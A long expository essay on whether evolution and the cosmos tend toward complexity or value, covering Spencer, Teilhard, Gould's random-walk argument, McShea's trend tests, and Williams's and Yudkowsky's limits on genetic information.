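# Arguments that evolution and the cosmos need not tend toward anything valuable

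## The belief in built-in progress, stated as an argument

Many thinkers have believed that evolution, or the universe as a whole, naturally tends toward higher and better forms of life and mind. The fullest form of this belief, cosmic teleology, holds that the universe or evolution moves toward a built-in goal. Milder forms assume no goal, only a law of nature that happens to bring improvement. Anyone who holds either form of the belief can expect the far future to turn out well without anybody steering it.

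From the 1960s onward, several writers argued against that expectation: the evolutionary biologists George Williams and Stephen Jay Gould, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who had earlier been an optimist. They attacked different parts of the belief, so it helps to lay out those parts first.

### Spencer, Teilhard and the transhumanists

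In his 1857 essay *Progress*, Herbert Spencer argued that whatever develops passes from the homogeneous (uniform throughout) to the heterogeneous (made of many unlike parts). A nebula condenses into a sun and planets, an egg becomes an animal, and a tribe in which each man makes his own weapons becomes a society of specialists. Spencer thought this happens because every force produces more than one change, so differences multiply. He concluded that progress is "a beneficent necessity", neither accidental nor within human control.

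Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, gave the belief a religious form. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he described evolution as an ascent toward consciousness and argued that it must culminate in a supreme consciousness, which he called the Omega Point. Individual minds would converge there and become more distinct from one another as they did.

In the 1990s transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities, held a secular version of this belief. Writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to continue what biological evolution had begun, but much faster. Prisco (2009), in *Teilhard and Transhumanism*, names both among the writers who took up Teilhard's work. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, says Teilhard was almost surely the first to discuss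 an acceleration of technology that ends in superhuman intelligence.

### The four premises

None of these writers set out the belief as a numbered argument. The progress argument below is a reconstruction of what they share.

1. Record: complexity and intelligence have risen over the history of life.
2. Cause: the rise comes from a tendency of the process itself.
3. Value: what the process favours is valuable, or brings value with it.
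4. Continuation: the tendency will persist under future conditions.

Therefore the process, left to run, will produce good outcomes.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, criticises a shorter version, which he calls the Panglossian view after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. It holds that evolution's past success gives good grounds for expecting it to keep leading in desirable directions. This moves directly from Record to Continuation. To justify that step, a defender would have to add Cause, because a rise that happened by luck gives little reason to expect more of the same, and Value, because a rise in something worthless gives no reason to be pleased.

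Spencer was cautious about Record, though it looks like the safest premise. In 1857 he judged the fossil evidence too fragmentary to show whether life as a whole had become more heterogeneous, and he left the question open out of respect for an authority who thought the evidence insufficient. According to a footnote in the later reprint, discoveries since then, especially in America, had settled the matter for certain groups of vertebrates. Teilhard de Chardin was bolder, claiming in *Some Reflections on Progress* that plotting the quantity and quality of nervous tissue on Earth against geological time would give a steadily rising curve.

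Teilhard knew that many biologists of his day accepted the changes but denied that they had any direction. He answered by pointing to the growth of brains, which he found in every living group, insects as well as vertebrates. This is more evidence for Record, but Cause needs something further, because a rise in the most complex forms could also be a passive trend, a random spread away from a lower limit with no bias toward increase. For Cause, Teilhard noted that life had flourished "in the Improbable" for 300 million years, which suggested to him some complicity on the part of the blind forces of the universe, and hence that the advance was inexorable. Bostrom gives the reason to distrust that inference, a bias called an observation selection effect. Even if life had died out early on almost every planet where it began, any surviving observers would look back on a long run of success, because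 only such a run produces observers.

The early authors argued least for their claims about value. Teilhard asserted value in an equation, "Progress = growth of consciousness". Spencer opened his essay by complaining that people call a change progress only because it makes them happier, and he proposed to study the changes apart from human interests. He defined progress as growing heterogeneity, so he could fairly conclude that heterogeneity grows. But he then called progress "beneficent", which brings back the human interests he had set aside, and the law that every force has many effects does not support that claim. His pages on the railway mention real benefits, such as cheaper goods, trips to the sea and visits to distant relations, but these show one growth in complexity helping people who were already there to enjoy it.

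The biologist Thomas Huxley, one of Darwin's most fervent supporters, came to reject any inference from nature to value. Larry Arnhart's *Evolutionary Ethics* recounts an 1893 lecture in which Huxley spoke of the "moral indifference of nature" and held that society's ethical improvement depends on combating the cosmic process.

Spencer and Teilhard differ on Continuation. Spencer wrote that the increase of heterogeneity must go on. Teilhard called the advance inexorable, but then said that progress would not continue "of its own accord" and made it depend on people choosing to unite freely. *The Phenomenon of Man* even allows for an ending in which evil grows alongside good to the end and humanity splits in two, with only one part reaching Omega. The progress argument is therefore simpler and less qualified than the view of Teilhard, one of its best-known sources.

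Scholars also disagree about how much cosmic teleology Spencer's work contains. Arnhart reads him as seeing all evolutionary history as moving toward a predetermined end of perfection, with societies so cooperative that they achieve perpetual peace. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer (1820—1903)* finds no teleological element and says that he thought progress was necessary only overall. The 1857 essay fits the encyclopedia's reading better, because it derives progress from earlier causes without appealing to a goal and accepts that a species whose circumstances become simpler will lose structure.

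Continuation is ambiguous. It could mean only that complexity will keep rising, or also that complexity will stay tied to value. The conclusion follows only if both are true. A process might have produced good things for a billion years because of conditions that then change, and afterwards produce more complexity but nothing good.

### Natural selection, fitness and trends

Spencer published his essay two and a half years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and it does not use natural selection. He attributed change in living things to the inheritance of changes that parents acquire through use and disuse. Darwin's mechanism is different. In its minimal form, it requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. When all three conditions hold, the variants that reproduce more become more common.

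Suppose that types A and B both breed true, and that A leaves 1.1 offspring per generation for every one that B leaves. After $t$ generations the ratio of A to B has grown by a factor of $1.1^t$. If A starts as one individual in a thousand, then after 100 generations there are nearly 14 As for every B, and A makes up about 93% of the population. A's share after a given number of generations depends only on the starting numbers and the relative rate of reproduction, so it would be the same even if A were less intelligent than B or incapable of happiness.

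Biologists call that input fitness, meaning success in leaving copies of one's genes, or of oneself, in later generations. The word's everyday meaning is misleading here, and Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" makes selection sound like a reward for excellence. Fitness is not even what most people want for themselves. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, and few men have any desire to do that.

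A trend is a change in some measured quantity in one direction over time, whatever its cause and whether or not it is good. For example, the Earth's day has grown longer over geological time, but nobody considers this an improvement. Progress is a trend toward what is better by some stated standard of value. Calling a trend progress therefore requires a standard as well as a measurement. Discussions of evolution often leave the standard unstated because words like "higher" and "advanced" already imply one.

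Parasites make the difference easy to see. *Sacculina* is a barnacle that lives on crabs. Its larva swims freely and has limbs, like the larvae of other barnacles. The female larva settles on a crab, gets inside and grows into a mass of rootlets that draw food from the host, with a sac of eggs that bulges out under the crab's abdomen. The adult has no limbs, segments or gut. It doesn't need a gut because it absorbs nutrients from the crab, and the lineage has done very well without one. Here adaptation went along with a loss of complexity in the adult body. Whether any of this is good is a separate question, and the harm to the crab, which the parasite sterilises, counts against it.

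The barnacle shows that a lineage can adapt without becoming more complex, so selection alone does not guarantee complexity. This one example does not refute Record, because the overall trend could still be upward, and Spencer had already allowed for such cases.

### What counts as valuable

The critics use "valuable" broadly. Bostrom lists humour, love, game-playing, art, friendship, parenting, scientific discovery, food and drink, and sport, all enjoyed for their own sake. He considers conscious experience more basic, because without it nobody would benefit from anything. He adds that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. The worry is therefore about a future in which no one has a welfare, or in which beings lead lives containing little that anyone would choose, and not about machines replacing people.

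This worry does not depend on any one theory of value. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, would find nothing good in a world without experience, and someone who thinks love or knowledge good in itself would find very little at best. Someone who holds that complexity or intelligence is good whether or not anybody is conscious can resist the worry, because on that view Value is true by definition. But then the conclusion of the progress argument is only that there will be more complexity, and it is again an open question why anyone should look forward to that.

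### The modest claim and the strong claim

People who reject the progress argument may then make one of two claims. The modest claim is that undirected processes (those that nobody steers toward a goal) need not lead to valuable outcomes. The strong claim is that these processes will probably destroy or crowd out what is valuable. Readers on both sides confuse the two claims, although the evidence for each is very different. Someone who thinks the future has a 90% chance of going well can still accept the modest claim.

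Undermining one premise of the progress argument is enough to support the modest claim, and so is describing a believable way for the process to continue while the good things disappear. Undermining a premise leaves the argument's conclusion unsupported, though it may still be true. Describing a logically possible scenario is not enough, since almost anything is logically possible; the scenario must also be one that present knowledge does not rule out.

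The strong claim is a forecast, so it needs evidence for three conditions. Selection must continue among future beings, strongly enough to eliminate the less competitive. The traits that win must exclude or displace what is valuable. And all attempts to stop this process by law, agreement or force must fail. A vivid scenario can make each step seem likely even when the whole is unlikely. If, for illustration, each condition has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 34%, which is too low to call the outcome probable.

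Bostrom says of the decline he describes, "This paper will not claim that this is what will happen", and he recommends agnosticism. Whether any model or evidence supports the strong claim is a separate question from whether the progress argument fails.

The critics dispute different premises. Gould (1995), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, rejects Cause. He says the small part of life's history that looks like progress arose for a structural reason, not from a drive toward progress. Williams disputes Value by separating reproductive success from both complexity and goodness. Yudkowsky also disputes Value, and in particular criticises the habit of trusting evolution as though a wise or kindly mind were behind it. Hanson disputes Continuation with a model of colonists competing at the edge of an expanding civilisation, where the winners may be whoever spreads fastest. Bostrom also mainly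 disputes Continuation, but he allows that complexity may keep growing and asks whether consciousness and enjoyment would continue with it.

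## Trends without a direction: Gould on the growth of complexity

Stephen Jay Gould made his fullest case against evolutionary progress in *Full House* (1996), a book about how people misread trends. He accepted that the most complex organisms alive today are more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, and that average complexity might have risen too. He therefore accepted most of Record but rejected Cause. He argued that nothing in evolution pushes life toward complexity, and that the rise is a side effect of life having started simple.

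As late as 1970, Gould described the history of most major animal groups as one of mechanical improvement. But according to Wright (1999), a journalist who criticised both *Wonderful Life* (1989) and *Full House*, Gould would not even concede in *Wonderful Life* that complexity had tended to grow. His position in *Full House* is more careful.

### The left wall and the random walk

Gould illustrated his method with baseball. No major-league player has batted .400 (a hit in 40% of official at-bats) for a season since 1941. Gould argued that such averages vanished because the general standard of play rose and the gap between the best players and the rest narrowed, not because batters declined, as many fans concluded. He urged readers to look at the whole range of variation, the "full house" of the title, because the extreme of a range can move even when nothing has pushed the range as a whole.

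Over the history of life, the most complex organisms have become more complex. Gould's explanation starts with what he called the left wall, the minimum complexity an organism needs to live. The earliest fossils are, loosely speaking, of bacteria, which are barely above this minimum. Their descendants could become more complex but could hardly become simpler. Gould wrote in 1995 that the modal, or most common, level of complexity has never changed and never will. He added that life consisted only of single cells for five-sixths of its history, which is odd if it has a predictable drive toward complexity. Bacteria still outnumber all other organisms. Gould also emphasized their total mass, but this point is weaker because more recent estimates put most of the planet's living mass in plants.

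Gould illustrated such a trend with a drunkard on a pavement between a brick wall and the street. The drunkard lurches both ways equally often, but the wall stops him on one side, so he eventually ends up in the street. The argument soon reached readers outside biology. Broderick (1997) summarised it for a transhumanist mailing list that January in *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress*.

The effect is easy to calculate. Put many walkers at position 0, beside the wall, and let each step left or right with equal chance, except that a left step at 0 leaves the walker in place. After one step half of them stand at 0 and half at 1. After two steps half are at 0, a quarter at 1 and a quarter at 2, so the mean is already 0.75, although no walker has any preference for the right. The mean creeps up because the wall cancels left steps at 0 and nothing cancels right steps. After $n$ steps it is close to

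$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}-\frac{1}{2},$$

which comes to about 7.5 after 100 steps and about 79 after 10,000. The leaders get much further: one walker in a thousand is beyond about 33 after 100 steps and beyond about 330 after 10,000. At both times the commonest position is still 0.

Now suppose each walker has a 60% chance of stepping right. After 10,000 steps, the mean and the most common position are both about 2,000, and even the slowest of a million walkers will normally have passed 1,500. The whole group has moved away from the wall. Yet someone who tracked only the mean, or only the leader, would report a rise in both cases. In *Full House*, Gould accuses believers in progress of making this mistake. *Complexity and technological evolution* found scarce and inconclusive evidence that technology has become more complex overall. It suggests that people are so sure of a rise for a similar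 reason, which is that they generalize from a few spectacular cases, such as the Apollo missions.

The fair walk does not match life perfectly. The share of walkers at the wall falls from 8% after 100 steps to 0.8% after 10,000, whereas bacteria show no sign of dwindling. Gould himself suggested that most lineages may tend slightly to lose complexity. *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, a short critique of the book, calls this absurd, because life that began extremely simple had to gain complexity before it could lose any.

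A general bias toward simplification is compatible with the lasting presence of many simple organisms, a higher average complexity than at the start, and a few very complex species. If each walker has a 55% chance of stepping left and a 45% chance of stepping right, the mean still rises from 0 at first, because the walkers start at the wall and can't move left of it. The mean levels off at 4.5. About 18% of the walkers are then at the wall at any moment, however long the walk continues, and the farthest of a million walkers is at around 70.

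### Passive and driven trends

In 1994 the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea named the two kinds of rise. He called the fair walk a passive trend and the walk with a rightward bias a driven trend. In a driven trend, a push toward increase acts on lineages across the whole range, not only on those next to the wall.

Whether a trend is driven or passive matters for forecasts, and so for Continuation. McShea's example was the supposed rise of intelligence among primates. If that trend is driven, it is reasonable to expect intelligence to increase further in the human line. If it is passive, humans, who are already far out on the tail of the distribution, are as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. A passive trend gives some reason to expect that one lineage or another will eventually go further than any has yet, but no reason to expect this of any particular lineage.

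McShea described three tests for telling passive from driven trends. The easiest is to look at the minimum complexity in a group. If the simplest members have become more complex along with the average, something has probably pushed the whole group toward complexity. If the minimum has stayed the same while the maximum has risen, passive spread is more likely.

Comparing ancestors with their descendants is more powerful because it lets researchers count how often complexity rose and how often it fell. But palaeontologists can seldom identify a true ancestor, so they usually compare earlier and later members of the same group. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, explains that under either kind of trend, a very simple ancestor will very likely have more complex descendants, so the ancestor has to lie well away from the wall.

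The remaining test uses skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution with a long tail on one side. Lineages that start near the lower limit of complexity can spread far only upward, so their distribution is skewed. A subgroup that branched off far above that limit has room on both sides, so under a passive trend it should spread roughly evenly. If it too has a long tail toward high complexity, a push toward complexity must also have acted far from the limit.

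McShea compared the backbones of ancestral mammals with those of their descendants, counting a backbone as more complex the more its vertebrae differed from one another. He used three metrics of this differentiation and found no tendency for complexity to increase. That is evidence against a universal push toward complexity, though backbones are one structure in one class of animals. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) quotes his verdict on his wider survey of structural and functional complexity, "Something may be increasing," and reports that he found some evidence of a trend but none that was conclusive.

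The trend toward larger horses disappears when researchers look at the whole group, although textbooks for a century presented horses as growing steadily from small ancestors to the modern animal. Fossil measurements by the palaeontologist Bruce MacFadden show that horses stayed between roughly 10 and 50 kilograms from 55 to 20 million years ago. After that, some lineages grew, others stayed much the same and others shrank. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, nobody would have drawn the famous sequence of ever larger horses.

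A trend may also be passive at one scale and driven at another. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates a group in which some lineages are driven upward and others downward, so that the group as a whole only spreads away from its lower limit. In *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, Wang (2001) therefore used skew to split an observed trend into driven and passive portions, and applied the method to the size of fossil rodents and the muscle geometry of brachiopods (shelled marine animals). For Cause, this means that a driven trend in one group, however well established, does not show that life as a whole is driven.

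### Size, parts and function

The best evidence that something drives evolution in one direction concerns body size. In *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015) tested a nineteenth-century generalisation that animal lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. They compiled body volumes for 17,208 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years. Mean volume rose 150-fold, or a little over fivefold in length. The maximum rose more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten.

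The team then ran simulations that began with the smaller species of each of five phyla. *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* (Stanford News, 2015) explains that each virtual species could split, stay the same or die out, and that a new species could be larger or smaller than its parent. When size did not affect survival, the simulation could not reproduce the rise in mean and maximum size. Noel Heim concluded that some active process must promote larger sizes.

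Gould had dismissed Cope's rule as an artefact of life having started small, so this result counts against him, though it is less clear how heavily. The minimum size did not rise, which suggests passive spread on McShea's easiest test, and most lineages did not grow steadily. The increase came mainly from classes that were already large early on and then branched into more genera than the smaller-bodied classes did. Heim and colleagues say that the pattern does not reflect widespread, persistent selection for larger size within populations. The bias was therefore in which classes multiplied, and it did not act on every lineage. The study also covered only animals, so it cannot show whether bacteria have become larger or more complex.

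Size is in any case not complexity. A large clam need not have more kinds of parts than a small one.

Although McShea found no trend in backbones, he and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue in *Biology's First Law* (2010) that diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. They call this the zero-force law. By complexity they mean only how many kinds of parts an organism has, or how much its parts differ. They illustrate the law with a picket fence. The pickets are alike when new, but one rots, another loses its paint and a third gets knocked, so the fence becomes more varied with no outside guidance.

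In the simplest case, two parts start out identical and then change independently, each by random amounts with variance $\sigma^2$ per generation. After $t$ generations the expected square of the difference between them is $2\sigma^2 t$, which grows as long as nothing interferes. The backbones don't contradict this, because selection for a spine that works could have held the tendency in check. If the law is right, Cause is true in a sense, but in that sense an unevenly rotted fence is also more complex than a new one.

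Walsh (2026), in *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den*, compares the zero-force law with a related idea, constructive neutral evolution. Suppose one protein happens to bind to another and stabilize it. Mutations that would have crippled the second protein on its own now do no harm, so they accumulate until the cell needs both proteins bound together, even though it works no better than before. In the Quandary Den, Walsh's artificial-life model of such processes, two kinds of interlocking complexity emerge although the organisms need no more information than before. This weakens another objection in *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, that extra complexity always carries some disadvantage and so must bring at least an equal benefit. If the disadvantage is slight enough, or if losing the part has become fatal, the complexity can persist without ever having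 brought such a benefit.

Other researchers build selection into the measure itself. For *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, the complexity of a genome is the amount of information it stores about its environment, and in a fixed environment natural selection forces that amount up. *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) objects that on this definition complexity has to keep rising until the genome holds all the information it can, which leaves no room for the loss of complexity that simple environments can favour. (George Williams had a separate reason for doubting an open-ended rise, a limit on how much genetic information selection can maintain.)

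Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, went further and proposed a new law of nature that covers stars and minerals as well as organisms. Their quantity is functional information. Choose a function $x$, and let $F(E_x)$ be the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least to degree $E_x$. Then

$$I(E_x)=-\log_2 F(E_x).$$

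An RNA molecule ten units long has $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,024 of them can speed up a reaction tenfold, that level of performance has 10 bits of functional information. If only one sequence can speed it up a hundredfold, that level has 20 bits. Under the proposed law, functional information increases when many configurations of a system undergo selection for one or more functions.

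The claim depends largely on its condition, which is that selection favours whatever performs $x$ better and that better performers are rarer among the possibilities. Where this holds, functional information for $x$ will go up. An enzyme may score highly for one reaction and close to zero for most others, so the quantity is defined only for a specified function. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate it for most complex systems, because this would require knowing how all the relevant configurations perform. They do not claim that evolution by selection has to be continuous or permanent.

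Their critics doubted that evolution has the direction the law implies. Root-Bernstein (2024) objected in a letter to the journal titled *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that increasing complexity allows for the pervasiveness of low-complexity entities. The answer is sensible, but it concedes the point Gould cared about most, since a law that permits a planet full of bacteria does not require the whole distribution to move. Some biologists have nevertheless taken the law as establishing a direction. The review *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* cites it to support the view that life progresses toward greater integration and information processing.

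The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch was much harsher. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), he accuses the proponents of such laws of knowing little evolutionary theory and of assuming that natural selection relentlessly pursues complexity. He sees no evidence for that assumption and plenty against it. Cells with nuclei have more elaborate ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) than bacteria, but do not build proteins faster or more accurately. Parasites typically evolve simpler genomes. The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes the main passages of Lynch's paper on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025).

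Lynch does think that a few lineages have grown more complex, and he attributes this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next. Drift is stronger in small populations and makes selection less efficient. Large organisms tend to have small populations, so selection is too weak to remove slightly harmful additions to their genomes, and these build up. Coyne agrees with most of this but objects to the phrase "small number of lineages", since most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors. If Lynch is right, the rise in genomic complexity does have a general cause, but that cause is weak selection, which is nearly the opposite of what believers in progress had in mind.

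### Arms races and the choice of measure

Wright makes the most readable case that selection itself pushes organisms toward complexity. He doesn't dispute that mutations are random, but he thinks Gould overlooked a reason why selection is more likely to make organisms more complex than simpler. Gould had argued that natural selection only adapts organisms to local environments, which change more or less at random as seas advance and retreat and the climate warms and cools. Wright replies that much of an organism's environment consists of other organisms. If they become more complex, a lineage needs more complexity to keep up, and its response changes the conditions the others face.

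Wright's example is the bombardier beetle, which stores a harmless chemical mixture in one compartment and a catalyst in another. When attacked, it combines them and sprays the scalding result at its enemy. Skunks and one species of mouse have evolved ways of making the beetle discharge harmlessly before they eat it. Biologists call such an escalation an arms race. Wright adds fossil evidence from Harry Jerison, who measured brain size relative to body size in extinct mammals. Relative brain size grew strongly over time in North American carnivores and the herbivores they hunted, but hardly grew in comparable South American herbivores, which Wright says faced no predators.

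This does show that a fair random walk is too simple a model for some lineages. The brain data are suggestive, but they compare only two continents, which differed in many ways. South America also had predators of its own, including flesh-eating relatives of the marsupials and giant predatory birds. More generally, arms races do not always produce complex bodies. Wong and colleagues mention the "billions-year war" between viruses and cells, but bacteria have been in that war from early on without evolving complex bodies. So arms races may well drive a trend in lineages that compete through nerves and muscles, without driving one in life as a whole.

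Gould had partly answered this argument in 1995, before Wright's essay appeared. He denied that changes seen in pigeons over a few generations can be extrapolated across geological time, because other processes intervene, especially mass extinctions. An asteroid can wipe out the competitors in an arms race for reasons unrelated to their competition, and whatever the race built up over ten million years can disappear with them. A general appeal to mass extinction does not settle how often this happened or how much accumulated complexity was lost each time, which are empirical questions.

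Wright also argues that some species was likely to reach high intelligence, even though *Homo sapiens* was lucky to be the one that did. Gould thought a replay of life would almost certainly produce nothing capable of reflecting on itself. The random walk model is more neutral between these views than either writer suggests. Even without bias, the leading walkers keep getting further out, so a passive trend is compatible with ever higher maximum complexity. But the model doesn't show whether greater complexity means having a brain, since an organism could have an extraordinarily complex chemistry or life cycle and be unable to think.

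Richard Dawkins, reviewing *Full House* in *Evolution* in 1997, objected that Gould had chosen the wrong measure. Dawkins agreed that there is no general progress if progress means approaching human complexity or intelligence. But he thought biologists should define it as the cumulative improvement of a lineage's fit to its own way of life, as more and more features come to work together. For example, selection must have assembled the eye's lens, retina, iris and other parts through many small improvements. By that definition adaptive evolution is inherently progressive, and Dawkins expected arms races to produce the longest periods of such progress.

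Dawkins was right that Gould's statistics have no bearing on this kind of improvement. On a scale of complexity, the parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* counts as a decline, however well it fits its way of life. Gould had little reason to dispute this, since he had said in 1995 that he knew of no way to build well-adapted structures except by natural selection. The two disagree largely over the word "progress". Dawkins's sort of progress is relative to each way of life, and it doesn't mean that life as a whole rises in a single ranking.

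According to *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans*, the physicist Paul Davies argues that complexity clearly grows if one looks at the direction in which the tree of life branches rather than at totals over the species alive at each time. But branches that start near the wall of minimum complexity will mostly lead to greater complexity in a passive trend too, so this measure cannot distinguish Gould's explanation from a driven trend.

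Many biologists had a low opinion of Gould as a theorist. John Maynard Smith, whom Wright quotes, said Gould was giving non-biologists "a largely false picture" of evolutionary theory, and Yudkowsky later attacked him in similar terms. But the random-walk argument doesn't depend on Gould's reputation, and anyone who doubts it can check it against McShea's tests.

### From Cause to Value

Cause is true for some quantities but unproven for the one the progress argument needs. Something beyond drift made marine animals larger. Parts may tend to diverge when nothing prevents it. Functional information rises under selection for a function, more or less by definition. But nobody has demonstrated a push toward complexity or intelligence across the whole range of living things, and the persistence of bacteria is hard to reconcile with a strong one. Gould has not refuted Cause either. He showed only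 that the rough shape of the record could have arisen without a push, which is enough for the modest claim.

Even if McShea's tests all showed a strong driven trend in complexity, that would not establish that evolution tends toward anything valuable. None of the measures in this debate depends on whether a life is worth living, or whether there is anyone to live it. For example, Wong and colleagues count the growth of the mineral kingdom as evolution in the same sense as the growth of life. The kinds of mineral increased from about 20 in the most ancient dust to more than 5,900 known on Earth, but the increase did not benefit the minerals.

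Function is no closer to value than complexity is, as examples from medicine show. *A new perspective on tumor progression* applies the idea of selection for function to cancer and treats a tumour as a system that acquires configurations that help it persist and grow. If that is correct, a tumour may gain functional information as it kills the patient. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* applies the same framework to ageing and warns that the word "function" is potentially misleading.

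To get from Cause to Value, a believer in progress would have to show that the driven trend brings something good with it. Wright attempts this by pointing out that altruism toward kin, and toward those who return favours, has evolved many times. Vampire bats, for instance, give some of the blood they have gathered to a needy friend. He infers that love and empathy were probably going to evolve from the start. This is a better argument than an appeal to complexity, because people have reason to value love and empathy. But Wright acknowledges that selection produces other things too. He observes that one thing people do for those they love is hate their enemies, and he counts death and suffering among the key ingredients of natural selection's creative energy.

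## Fitness is neither complexity nor goodness: Williams on natural selection

The evolutionary biologist George Williams doubted that reproductive success leads to either complexity or goodness. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), he gave a reason to expect genetic information to stop accumulating. In 1988, he addressed the moral question that Wright's hopes for love and empathy raise, and concluded that natural selection is worse than indifferent.

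### A ceiling on genetic information

Every generation makes some errors in copying its genes. Most errors that have any effect are harmful, and selection removes them because their carriers leave fewer offspring. Selection also occasionally spreads a useful new variant. Williams thought that selection adds a certain amount of information in each generation, while mutation and other random processes remove some, and that they remove more as the total grows. Eventually the losses match the gains and the total levels off.

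In the simplest version, selection adds an amount $a$ per generation, and random changes destroy a fraction $m$ of the information $I$ already there:

$$I_{t+1}=I_t+a-mI_t.$$

The total stops rising at $a/m$. If $a$ is 1 and $m$ is 0.001, that limit is 1,000 units. A genome with 100 units gains 0.9 in the next generation, one with 900 gains 0.1, and one with 1,500 would lose 0.5.

Williams suggested that most organisms reached a ceiling on genetic information long ago. In a passage that Yudkowsky (2007) quotes in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, he wrote that all organisms above the level of perhaps the simpler invertebrates may have had much the same amount of information in their cell nuclei since perhaps the Cambrian period, half a billion years ago. On this view, a human's genes hold about as much information as a worm's but do different things. Williams hedged the claim with "perhaps" and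 "may", and he had no genome sequences to check it against.

It is possible to put a rough number on the ceiling. Suppose that selection maintains $G$ sites in the genome (positions that each hold one of the four DNA letters), and that each site suffers a harmful mutation with probability $\mu=10^{-8}$ per generation. An offspring escapes all new harmful mutations with probability of about $e^{-\mu G}$. Suppose also that each parent has four offspring, one of which must survive to replace it. (In a sexual species, a couple would have eight and two would have to survive.) For a lineage without harmful mutations to keep going, at least one of the four must on average be free of new ones:

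$$4e^{-\mu G}\geq 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G\leq\frac{\ln 4}{\mu}\approx\frac{1.386}{10^{-8}}\approx 1.4\times 10^{8}.$$

Selection can therefore maintain at most about 140 million sites, less than 5% of the roughly 3 billion in a human genome. People carry two copies of the genome and both mutate, which halves the number of different sites that selection can maintain.

This result doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000. It may spread to 10,000 people before selection starts to eliminate it, so it eventually causes about as many deaths as a mutation that kills its first carrier as an embryo.

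That reasoning assumes that each mutation lowers survival by the same proportion whatever other mutations are present. It also assumes that there is no truncation selection, in which the individuals with the largest number of harmful mutations die and all the others survive. Under truncation, one death can remove many mutations. Suppose that individuals carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with ordinary random variation, and that only the quarter with the fewest survive. In a sexual population, where the reshuffling of genes keeps restoring most of that variation, selection can then remove nearly ten mutations per individual in each generation, compared with 1.4 in the basic case. The bound rises to nearly a billion sites, and it rises further if individuals start with more mutations. Real selection probably lies in between, since animals that compete for a fixed number of territories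 undergo something like truncation and animals that die of a rare disease do not.

If accidents kill half the offspring regardless of their genes, that leaves only a factor of two for selection, and the bound falls to about 69 million. Increasing the number of offspring from four to forty raises the bound to only about 370 million. One of Yudkowsky's commenters suspected that in large animals most of the necessary deaths happen unnoticed among eggs, sperm and embryos. The mutation rate has a much stronger effect, because halving it doubles the bound. Yudkowsky said that real evolutionary progress could follow the appearance of a new way of correcting copying errors, which would raise the bound.

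Yudkowsky had earlier tried to derive a firm limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He calculated that the human genome could contain at most about 25 megabytes of meaningful information, or 100 million sites. But the derivation wrongly assumed that selection supplies only about one bit of information per generation. In a sexual population, selection can change the frequency of many variants at once. Computer simulations did not support the mathematics, and Yudkowsky apparently recognised the error without replacing the calculation. The weaker view that survived is that evolution probably has some speed limit and some bound on complexity, though this may not be the right argument for them.

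Other researchers have derived related limits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 result that the genetic information expressed in part of an organism cannot increase faster than a certain rate, which depends on the selection pressure on that part. This limits the speed of growth but not the total, because slow growth can continue for a very long time. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, proposes that organisms cannot become more complex than the environment that selects them. But if other organisms make up much of that environment, as Wright argued about arms races, then this ceiling may rise as those organisms become more complex.

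Krakauer adds that learning can overcome the limit on how fast information reaches the genome, although he thinks learning is subject to the same fundamental constraint. This matters for the progress argument because people who believe in progress seldom care about the information in cell nuclei as much as they care about minds, and a mind gets much of what it knows from outside its genes. A species with a fixed amount of genetic information could also evolve a better brain while losing other traits. Yudkowsky thinks this happened in humans, who have weak muscles, no fangs and a poor sense of smell, and who can no longer make many of the micronutrients they need. A commenter doubted that these losses come close to balancing the gain in the brain. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the losses or the gain, and the trade-off is necessary only if the human genome already holds as much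 information as it can.

### Whether Gould misdescribed the field

In *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, Yudkowsky mainly accused Gould of misleading the public. By his account, many biologists once had a romantic belief in progress, Williams refuted it in 1966, and the field accepted the refutation and moved on. Thirty years later, Gould's *Full House* attacked the old belief as if biologists still held it. Yudkowsky thought Gould presented the field as still confused because he would have been caught if he had passed off Williams's solution as his own. "He stole Williams's chaos," Yudkowsky wrote, and he called this the moral equivalent of scientific fraud.

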